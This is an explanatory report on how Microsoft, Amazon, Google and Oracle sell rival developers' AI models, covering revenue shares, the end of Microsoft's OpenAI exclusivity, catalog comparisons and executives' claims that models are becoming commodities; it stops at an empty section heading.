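# Cloud Companies That Host Rival AI Models: Competition on Compute and Responsibility for Safety

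## What does a cloud company sell when it sells another company's AI model?

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet, so that a bank or a hospital can run its software without buying its own machines. The largest are known as hyperscalers, which here means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. All four now also sell access to AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and many of those models come from other developers. Amazon customers can use Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft customers can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and many more. The developers of the most capable models, called frontier labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is part of Google.

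A cloud company that sells another company's AI model alongside its own is like a supermarket that stocks a famous brand beside its own. But the cloud company may have other ties to its rival that a supermarket usually doesn't have to a brand. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models for their own staff to use.

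People who work on AI safety care about this business for two reasons. First, the largest cloud companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and observers disagree about whether that spending speeds up the development of more dangerous systems or draws competition away from it. Second, it is unclear who is to blame when a hosted model (one that customers use on a cloud company's computers, whoever developed it) helps someone do harm, since the developer, the cloud company and the customer all contributed.

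### From the chip to the screen

The industry has five layers. The bottom layer is chips, most of them Nvidia's, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Google calls its AI chips TPUs. The second layer is the data centers that house, power and cool the chips. Microsoft's Fairwater sites each hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that the company tries to multiply its training capacity by ten every 18 to 24 months. The third layer is cloud services: storage, networking, security and customer accounts. The fourth is models, and the fifth is applications, such as Microsoft's Copilot or OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google works in every layer. Anthropic makes models and applications and rents most of what they run on, partly from hyperscalers and partly from neoclouds,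 newer companies such as Lambda and Nscale that mainly rent out AI chips.

Companies rarely publish what they earn from each layer. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes to computing capacity rented at short notice. The model layer brings in a great deal of money, but much of it goes to the layers below. Computing and infrastructure took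 about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to calculations in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

That bill pays for two kinds of work. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Developers measure inference in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and usually charge by the token. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, and the cost of computing and infrastructure for research on future models at $9.7 billion. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Zinner's total for all compute and infrastructure, which is 55 percent of revenue,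 or about $9 billion. It may include other research costs. Even using Zinner's total, subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving customers leaves about $6.6 billion for everything else, well over twice as much.

The same machines can train AI models and run them for customers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel that the company would use a site like Fairwater for a big training run and then for generating data and running inference. A company could therefore also use a data center it builds to serve customers to train the next model.

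Models also differ in whether their weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and a cloud can host those models only under a contract with the developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, subject to its license. A cloud that offers an open-weight model may be competing with dozens of other hosts selling the same model.

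### One request, from account to invoice

Customers usually reach hosted models through a model marketplace, a cloud service that offers many developers' models under one account. Examples include Microsoft's Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock, and Google Cloud's Model Garden.

Suppose an insurance company wants software that summarizes claims. It needs an account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud, registered in a country where the model's developer has chosen to sell. An engineer then opens a catalog of more than 1,900 models, picks one, sees the price and accepts the license. Microsoft divides the catalog into models that it sells itself, under its own product terms, and a much larger group from partners, who set the price and license while Microsoft runs the machines. Claude is in the partner group. (The two groups come with different promises about support and safety review, which matter later.)

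Deploying the model creates a secret key and an endpoint, which is an internet address where the insurer's software can send requests. One endpoint and one key can work for models from many developers, and according to Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions*, customers can switch between these models without changing their code. Engineers call software built this way model-agnostic.

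The insurer's program then sends the text of a claim. For language models in this kind of deployment, Azure by default screens the input and output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, though the customer can switch the filter off. A Microsoft-managed machine runs the model and returns the summary. If the insurer chose a global deployment, that machine may be in any Azure region with spare capacity, but stored data stays in the geography the customer picked.

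Microsoft handles customers' prompts and outputs itself and says it does not share them with the model's developer or use them to train models. It may, however, give the developer customers' contact details and the volume of their use. These terms may not apply to every model, since Microsoft refers Claude customers to Anthropic's own data-processing terms.

Microsoft bills the insurer each month for input and output tokens, and may charge separately for filtering. A second option, which suits open-weight models in particular, is for the customer to put the weights on virtual machines reserved for its own use and pay for machine time, regardless of how many tokens it processes. Customers who choose this option and want a safety filter have to connect it themselves.

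### Who keeps the money

The cloud then passes the developer its share. These splits are normally confidential, but Reuters obtained a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026. Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and received about $351 million, or roughly 16 cents of every dollar, according to a Chinese-language account of the Reuters report (龙, 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*).

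OpenAI appears to keep a much smaller share of its sales through Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that OpenAI keeps about 20 cents of each dollar a customer spends on its models through a cloud partner. Taken literally, the figures mean that the other developer keeps 84 cents to OpenAI's 20. Bargaining power is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and part of it probably depends on who pays for the machines that run the model.

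The companies also book these sales differently. Anthropic records the full amount the customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the client and bears ultimate responsibility for delivering the product. Anthropic's view is that it does. The two labs answer this question in opposite ways for the same kind of sales channel, though the accounting doesn't determine who is liable for harm.

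### Three businesses under one roof

The business described so far is a managed model service, in which the cloud company runs the model, keeps the customer's account and takes a fee. Hyperscalers have two other AI businesses, and arguments about "the clouds" often go wrong because they confuse the three.

One is renting computing power to the labs. In the simplest form, bare-metal compute, the cloud provides raw servers and the lab runs everything on them, so the cloud ordinarily sees little of what the lab is doing. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, over periods that end between 2033 and 2036. Sean calculates that this is roughly $34 billion a year in total. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows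 Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If that share and the 16-cent fee both held at the third quarter's pace of sales, marketplace fees would come to about $5 billion a year. The rent is several times larger, but the clouds have to buy chips and electricity before they can earn it.

Anthropic also rents Nvidia-based capacity from a rival, SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. The deal is worth up to $120.5 billion. Zinner notes that either side can cancel the deal on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027.

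The remaining business is the cloud company's own models and applications. Google sells Gemini. Microsoft sells Copilot, and it trains some models itself and buys others. Customers pay for a finished product and may not know or care whose model it uses. Nadella told Patel that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has an automatic setting that picks a model for each task, and that GitHub would bundle rival companies' coding agents into one subscription, like cable television. He said "time will tell" whether the profit will go to the model or to the software around it.

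Amazon rents chips and cloud infrastructure to Anthropic and, as Fortune (2026) reports, sells Claude to its own business customers through Bedrock. It also competes with Anthropic for those customers. According to 龙, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how much computing they allot to it and how hard they promote its models.

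### Why buy a model from a cloud at all?

The insurer could have bought the model directly from the developer, but it may have already committed to spending money with a cloud company. Large organizations often promise a cloud company a minimum amount of business over several years in exchange for a discount, and they owe the money even if they use less. Cloud companies commonly count purchases in their marketplaces toward this minimum, so an insurer with $5 million left to spend on Azure before its contract ends can buy a model with money it already owes. An account with the developer would be a new expense. The insurer's lawyers and security staff have also already approved Azure.

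Anthropic's figures are consistent with this explanation. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 11 percent of its revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, and the company told investors that the clouds' sales networks give it a reach it could not easily build alone. The figures do not show how much customers were drawn by prepaid commitments and how much by convenience, and the share barely changed in the first half of 2026.

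Labs make similar commitments, with far more at stake. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum in its contracts with them. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal only for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and it can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it. But about 80 percent of Anthropic's own revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. A lab in that position needs to keep sales growing quickly just to meet its existing commitments. Amazon is also at risk if Anthropic can't pay, because Anthropic's $110 billion commitment makes up about 19 percent of all the future business that Amazon's cloud had under contract at the end of September 2026.

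### Two kinds of race

People who say that AI companies are racing may mean a capability race or a capacity race. In a capability race, developers compete to build the most capable model. Safety researchers worry about this race because a developer that fears falling behind has less time to test a system and more reason to release it early. In a capacity race, companies compete to own computing power and win customers who will pay for it, so they compete for land, electricity, chips and long contracts.

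A company can compete on computing capacity, on model capability, or on both. Oracle builds data centers for other companies' models but does not develop a frontier model. Anthropic develops frontier models largely on rented machines. Google competes on both, and under its contracts with Anthropic, its spending on capacity also equips a competing model developer.

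## How did every major cloud come to sell its rivals' models?

For more than three years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Microsoft was the only cloud company that sold OpenAI's leading models to businesses. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) traces the partnership to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft became OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and the only outside company with a license to its technology, and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was the only one that could sell access to the models.

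Some customers chose their cloud for the AI models it offered. Superhuman, formerly called Grammarly, went to Microsoft for AI services because no other cloud had OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere*.

Amazon had no partner like that. It announced Bedrock in 2023 as a service for models from several developers, and over the next three years it offered Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models alongside its own. Amazon says Bedrock's principle is to let customers choose the best model for every use case, which suited a company that could not sell the best-known model.

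### Microsoft stocks OpenAI's competitors

Microsoft's exclusive rights limited where OpenAI could sell its models but left Microsoft free to sell anyone's. In 2025, Microsoft began to fill Azure's catalog with OpenAI's competitors' models.

In January Microsoft added R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published R1's weights that month under a license that lets anyone host the model, so Microsoft did not have to negotiate. In May Microsoft announced that it was adding Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). It put Grok in the group of models that it sells under its own terms, alongside models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Customers who had reserved capacity on Azure could use it for any model in that group, so they could easily move work away from OpenAI without leaving Microsoft.

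Claude followed in November, in a deal that also committed Anthropic to rent Azure capacity. Customers could then buy Claude on all three of the largest American clouds, while OpenAI's leading models were still on only one. Cloud marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue that year, so OpenAI was missing out on a large sales channel.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was reducing its reliance on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had been its main supplier, but the exclusivity between them weakened in January 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships*. In May, OpenAI agreed to rent capacity from Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025) lists Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave as its other suppliers that July. Google was running ChatGPT for OpenAI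 in several countries by then, but it still could not sell OpenAI's leading models to its own customers.

### The October 2025 agreement

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms with OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match any other supplier's offer of computing power, so OpenAI could buy from whichever supplier it liked. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

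The terms for selling models were much tighter. Azure kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Those rights would last until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. OpenAI could develop products with other companies, but any offered as an API had to run on Azure. Non-API products could run on any cloud.

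OpenAI could also sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. It had already released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, that summer. Oracle began offering them on November 18, and in December Amazon added two safety-focused versions to Bedrock as part of a batch of 18 open-weight models. *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the batch its largest expansion so far. The batch also included small Gemma models from Google and a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. By the end of 2025, customers could buy some OpenAI models from Amazon or Oracle, but not OpenAI's best ones.

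### A dispute about memory

The distinction between an API and a product lasted less than six months. In February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership: Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI would spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. They also planned to build a "stateful runtime environment" for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks.

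A stateless API treats every request as new, so the customer's software has to send everything the model needs each time, including earlier parts of the conversation. A stateful service keeps track of what the agent has done so far, which tools it has open and whose permissions it is using. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft said that nothing had changed. It said Azure was still the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs, and any stateless call to an OpenAI model that came out of the Amazon partnership would run there.

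This distinction was hard to maintain because an agent with a memory still works by sending a model one request after another. Whether Amazon's product broke the agreement depended on which part of the product one looked at. In March, Microsoft executives worried that the product did break it, and the company considered legal action against both partners, according to press reports collected in The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*.

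### April 27, 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter by dropping exclusivity. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap. The Next Web reports that the percentage is 20.

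Futurum Group's figure that OpenAI gets about 20 cents of each dollar spent through a cloud partner therefore can't apply to Microsoft's own sales on Azure since April.

OpenAI's payments also stopped depending on its technical progress, so reaching AGI would no longer affect the revenue share. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the October terms, a formal declaration from OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and Azure's exclusive rights would have depended on the panel's verdict.

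Microsoft did keep one advantage in distribution, because OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. The exception is when Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs, an odd phrase that Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes to mean unable or unwilling. So far the head start has been short, at most five days for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI unveiled the model on September 3, and Microsoft first offered it through a limited-access program. Amazon made it generally available on September 8, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

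### From one cloud to four

The day after the April amendment, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced OpenAI's latest models, its coding agent Codex, and the disputed agent service under a new name. The first models included GPT-5.4. Every request would run on Bedrock, and customers could pay for the models and Codex out of their existing AWS commitments.

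By early June OpenAI's models and Codex were generally available on AWS, so ordinary customers could buy them with normal support. OpenAI argued that selling through a cloud that companies had already approved removed one of the biggest barriers to adoption. On June 10 OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement with Oracle that would let Oracle customers spend prepaid cloud credits on OpenAI's models.

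Google came last, on October 21, when it put GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper OpenAI models into its Model Garden, but only as a private preview for selected business customers. OpenAI and Google announced the deal together, and *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reported that general availability would follow within weeks. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no general release of the models through November 23.

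### Why each side gave up exclusivity

OpenAI needed more customers. It had promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, $100 billion with Amazon and $300 billion with Oracle, while its revenue target for 2026 was $30 billion. On the day of the April amendment, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several internal targets for revenue and users, and that its finance chief had warned colleagues that slower growth could make those computing bills hard to pay. OpenAI replied that it was "firing on all cylinders." Many of the businesses it hoped to win already kept their data and software on AWS. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* points out that, to reach them, OpenAI gave up its share of what Microsoft earns from its models.

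Microsoft's reasons are less obvious, since it held the monopoly. Its stated aims were simplicity, flexibility and certainty, but the terms suggest more concrete motives. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI for sales on Azure. It still collects a share of OpenAI's sales through other clouds, and the February statement made clear that the revenue share had always covered those sales. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so it gains if OpenAI grows. And it avoided a lawsuit over the meaning of "stateless" against a partner whose models its own products use.

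Microsoft had also become less dependent on OpenAI. By April it was selling Claude and Grok, and releasing models of its own. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company for its customers, describes Foundry's model service as becoming Microsoft's "supply chain for enterprise AI" and expects its automatic router to choose models more often. A business like that benefits more from a wide range of suppliers than from an exclusive one. I think the money and the legal dispute mattered more, though, because Microsoft could have added other suppliers without giving up exclusivity with OpenAI.

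Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said that customers had been asking for OpenAI's models for a very long time, and Amazon had reason to worry that more of them would move their data to Azure, as Superhuman had.

Google had more to lose, because Gemini now competes with OpenAI's models inside Google's own store. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that he read the deal as a sign of confidence. He did not expect it to hurt Google much, since customers still pay for its cloud platform, data services and security whichever model they use. Google's pricing fits that view. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes savings plans that lower token prices across different developers' models for customers who commit to a monthly amount, so Google secures the spending before the customer picks a model.

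The order of the deals suggests another motive. When an AI developer owes a cloud company large sums for computing, the cloud company has good reason to help it find customers, even if their models compete. OpenAI was renting computers from Google for more than a year before Google sold OpenAI's models. It made its $100 billion commitment to Amazon two months before its models appeared on Bedrock, and its $300 billion contract with Oracle also came before Oracle offered them. Anthropic promised to rent Azure capacity at the same time as its models were listed there.

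### Oracle's two businesses

Oracle opened its model service in January 2024 with models from Meta and Cohere, a Canadian developer (Oracle, 2024). Oracle has no frontier model of its own to protect from competition, and it now markets its cloud as a "model-agnostic AI platform" that also offers Grok, Gemini and OpenAI's models.

Oracle sells some models that other companies run. It offers Gemini through Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Oracle's *New Regions for Google Gemini 2.5 in OCI Generative AI* (2026). xAI hosts the Grok models on its own platform, according to an Oracle statement carried by Intelligence Community News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle’s Top Secret Classified regions*. For these models Oracle is closer to a reseller, and its database customers can buy them through an account and bill they already know.

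Oracle has a far larger business as a main builder of Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers. Its five-year, $300 billion contract for that work averages $60 billion a year, twice OpenAI's revenue target for 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and called it its largest training run yet.

Oracle's catalog includes models from many developers, but its construction business depends heavily on one of them, OpenAI. Investors reacted to that dependence in April, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed targets and Oracle's shares fell by more than 4 percent, more than those of the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. Oracle can't easily find another tenant for a site that size, even though a customer such as a bank can switch from GPT to Claude in an afternoon.

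### What the four catalogs hold and lack

Advertised model counts are not much use for comparing catalogs. Microsoft advertises more than 11,000 models in Foundry but cites about 1,900 in its documentation. The larger number probably includes many more open models from Hugging Face, a public model library. Amazon claims "hundreds." Most business customers care about a few families of models, and the catalogs have become very similar in which of those they offer.

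The table draws on the companies' own catalogs and announcements. Amazon's entries date from early November 2026 and Google's from late November. Most of Oracle's are from early 2026, so it may have added models since.

| Model family | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Yes, with first release | Yes | Private preview | Announced in June 2026, payable with cloud credits |
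| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Google's Gemini | Not listed | No, only the smaller Gemma models | Yes | Yes, through Google's platform |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, hosted by xAI |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes, newest version in preview | Not listed |
| Meta | Llama | Llama | Newer Muse models in preview | Llama |

Google sells its rivals' models but keeps Gemini, its best model family, off AWS and Azure, its two closest cloud competitors. This is the most striking gap in the major clouds' catalogs. Google claims to be the only hyperscale cloud with Gemini, Claude and GPT, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). The catalogs support that claim if GPT's private preview counts. Google hasn't explained why it offers Gemini through Oracle but not through Amazon or Microsoft. A plausible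 reason is that Gemini can still draw customers away from AWS and Azure, whereas Oracle's customers mostly come for its databases and would be unlikely to move to Google for a model.

Clouds also differ in which versions of a model they offer. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists DeepSeek V3.2 as the newest DeepSeek model on Bedrock, while Google added an update to V4.1 Flash on November 16. Some models are open only to approved customers. For instance, when Anthropic first offered its Mythos model through Google Cloud, only a select group could use it.

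Two clouds can sell the same model but have different roles in providing it. Since October 22, Google Cloud customers have had a second way to buy Claude, in which Anthropic runs the service and processes the data while Google handles the billing. OpenAI's models on Google Cloud run on dedicated Google machines, but neither company has said who operates the service from day to day.

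## What do cloud executives mean when they say that models are becoming commodities?

Now that the big cloud companies offer nearly the same models, their executives often talk as if it hardly matters which model a customer picks, and some call models commodities. A commodity is a good whose sellers are interchangeable to buyers, so sellers can compete only on price, and the price falls toward the cost of production. Wheat and copper come close. Cloud executives often mean something weaker, that no single developer will take the whole market. But three or four developers could share a market and still charge far more than their costs.

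### Nadella's argument in 2025

Satya Nadella made the weaker claim in February 2025, when he told Patel in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough* that corporate buyers would not tolerate a market with one winner. Investors had told him that Amazon had won the cloud business, but he knew from selling to companies that they would want a second supplier. He also expected open-source models to restrain the closed ones, and governments to step in if AI turned out to be as powerful as people said.

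Patel pointed out that people could once have dismissed the cloud as a commodity too, since it was only "a chip and a box," but Microsoft earns excellent margins on it. Nadella agreed, saying that "at scale, nothing is commodity," because few companies know how to run data centers in more than 60 regions. The same reasoning could apply to the labs, since few companies know how to train a frontier model.

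A month later he sounded surer. "The models are getting commoditized," he said in March, and he placed the real value in products and the system around the model, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* (2026). But that same month, at a venture capital firm's annual meeting on March 18, he said it was unsettled whether the value would end up in models, infrastructure or applications, according to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025). He was confident only that the world would need more compute.

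He gave a fuller argument in November 2025, in the interview about Microsoft's Fairwater data centers. Dwarkesh Patel's co-interviewer was Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nadella told them that a model developer may suffer a "winner's curse." Economists use that phrase for auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Nadella used it more loosely, for a lab that does all the hard work of building the best model and then can't profit from it. His reasoning went roughly like this:

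1. The world will always have an open-weight model that is fairly capable.
2. A company with its own data and good scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and information and makes up for its weaknesses) can take a copy of that model and train it for its own tasks.
3. If a lab charges too much, such a company will switch to its own version or to another lab.
4. The lab therefore can't hold its price up for long, however much it spent on training.

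Whether models are becoming commodities depends largely on how good "fairly capable" is, because companies will pay extra for a better model if the difference matters to their work. Commoditization also requires someone to keep paying to train open-weight models that are nearly as good and giving them away, since outsiders can't copy a private model's weights.

Dylan Patel objected that Anthropic's margins on running its models had grown during 2025, even as more open Chinese models came out. Nadella didn't dispute this. He said the idea of building a successful company by just wrapping someone else's model had "probably gotten debunked," and that the winner's curse could be argued both ways.

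Nadella also said he would be wrong if one model were better than all the others "with massive distance," because its developer would then take everything. Dwarkesh Patel said this could happen if a model learned on the job as people do, and copies of it worked throughout the economy and pooled what they learned. The most widely used model would then improve fastest, and customers would have less and less reason to use another. Nadella conceded that if a single model saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match." But he didn't expect that to happen in every field, country and type of business at once, and he noted that programmers were already using several models.

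The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025) took this answer as evidence that Nadella does not believe in AGI. That reading may be too strong, but his argument depends on a forecast about the technology as well as on economics. People who expect continual learning to work well across the economy should find his argument much less convincing.

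### The June 2026 essay

By the following summer, Nadella was describing models differently. He told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that he had first thought of them as stateless APIs and then as something like databases, but had decided they were "really more than that." He now thought every company needed to build its own learning machine.

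When an insurer uses a model to summarize claims, each correction a claims handler makes contains information about what the insurer wants. The insurer could save these corrections and use them to build a private test, which engineers call an eval. It could also set up a practice environment in which a model attempts old claims and receives a score. Reinforcement learning, a training method, uses such scores to make successful behavior more likely. The insurer could then compare several developers' models on its own test and switch when another one did better.

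Nadella gave the example of Microsoft's work with the food company Land O'Lakes, where he said a model with 5 billion parameters delivered the same outcome on one task as a model with 500 billion.

On June 14, Microsoft's Satya Nadella published an essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable," on his blog and on X, where it drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*. Much of the text appears in Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026). Nadella feared "a few models that eat everything they see." He wrote that AI models can continuously absorb the expertise of people and organizations and commoditize it, so the commodity in this essay is the customer's knowledge. He proposed that each company own the learning system around the model. A company passes his test of ownership if it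 can replace a general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built up around the model.

The Decoder took the change of tone as a sign that models were becoming commodities more slowly than Nadella had hoped. That seems right, because the fear in the essay that model developers could capture all the returns from an economy makes little sense if models are already commodities. Developers of interchangeable products compete their profits away. The essay is consistent with what Nadella said in March 2025 only if we add a condition to his forecast, that models will become commodities if customers take care to stay able to switch.

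His view had also moved closer to Dwarkesh Patel's scenario. In November he doubted that one model would learn from everybody, but in June he warned that a few might and advised companies to keep their most useful lessons to themselves. If enough companies followed that advice, the leading model would have less to learn from, which would make "game set match" less likely.

Nadella added that "the political economy will simply not tolerate" a future in which a few models take all the value, and he compared it to the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial regions. The comparison is odd because outsourcing still happened despite the anger it caused, and by his own account people are still living with the consequences.

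Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) called the essay a rebuke to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Climateer Invest read it the same way. Nadella returned to the subject a week later in a Wall Street Journal interview, spending most of it on who controls AI and who gains from it, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*.

### Does the same data produce the same model?

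The press credits Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, with the bluntest statement of the claim that models are becoming commodities. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *All LLMs Are Trained on the Same Data* quotes him as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI all train their models on the same public internet data: "So they're all basically the same. And that's why they're becoming commoditized so quickly." The article says he made the remark on Oracle's December 2025 earnings call. IBTimes UK's *Larry Ellison Says AI Race Will be Led by Those with Access* also places the remark on that call, but quotes it in slightly different words.

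The transcript of Oracle's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* contains neither version. It garbles several names, but it is unlikely to have dropped a whole passage. Ellison may have said the words somewhere else. On the December 10 call, he said that training models on public data was the largest and fastest-growing business in history, and that models reasoning on private data would be "an even larger and more valuable business."

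He had explained the premise at more length in a keynote speech on October 14. According to *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), he said that developers train ChatGPT, Anthropic's models, Grok and Llama on "all of the data on the Internet." He said the models also need access to private data to reach their peak value, and that most of the world's high-value data is already in Oracle databases. If the disputed quotation is included, the full argument is that models trained on the same data will be the same, so the private records a model can consult will distinguish one company's AI from another's.

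The premise about data is only partly true. Ellison mentioned in the keynote that developers also train on synthetic data, which computers generate. Labs also buy data. Scale, which sponsored Dwarkesh Patel's February podcast, advertised data for the later stages of training and named Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as partners. Dylan Patel said in November that labs were building practice environments where models learn to use Excel, shop on Amazon or book flights. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts, so rivals that train in different environments learn different things.

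Even if all the labs had used identical data, they could have made different models, because they make different choices about how to train. In coding, for example, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had an early lead, but Nadella told Stratechery that Anthropic then "showed up with a model" and a new approach, in which the AI works through a task in a loop instead of suggesting the next few lines. Microsoft had to catch up. Ellison also distinguished between models in his keynote, describing Anthropic's as generating code and ChatGPT as solving legal or medical problems.

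Oracle's own product doesn't depend on models being the same. Oracle's *Financial Analyst Meeting 2025* (2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a company's records for passages relevant to an employee's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights don't change, so the company can keep its data private and use the same records with GPT, Gemini or Grok. This gives Ellison a sounder argument than the one about training data. A bank's records may matter more to the quality of an answer than the choice between two good models, even if the models differ. But the choice of model still matters, because a better model will usually get more out of the same records.

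### Many models, each good at something

Amazon makes a more modest claim. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's sales through partner companies, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, that "there isn't one model to rule them all." She said that some customers want speed and others want low cost, and that a model that suits coding may not be the best one for analyzing a business.

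Borno's claim is a good reason for a cloud to stock more than a hundred models, but it doesn't make them commodities. It suggests that they are less interchangeable than that word implies. A pharmacy also stocks many drugs because no one drug treats every disease, and a patented drug with no good substitute can still be very expensive. If Claude were clearly best for one kind of work and GPT for another, each developer could charge more to the customers who needed its specialty.

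In the same article, Justin Copie, who runs the consulting firm and AWS partner Innovative Solutions, came closer to calling models commodities. He said that models had mostly become "smart enough," so choosing one was now a business decision and no longer a question of which was smarter. That could well be true of summarizing claims. Models can be close to commodities for a task once several do it well enough for the buyer to choose on price, as Microsoft says Land O'Lakes could. It's less likely to be true of work that even the best models often get wrong, such as long programming projects or original research, where buyers still have a reason to pay for the strongest model.

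Google Cloud's savings plans cover several developers' models, but Google keeps Gemini off AWS and Azure. It would gain little from this if it thought customers saw Gemini as interchangeable with Claude and GPT. Google seems to treat other companies' models as products to offer and Gemini as a reason for customers to choose its cloud.

### Does it matter that the speakers profit?

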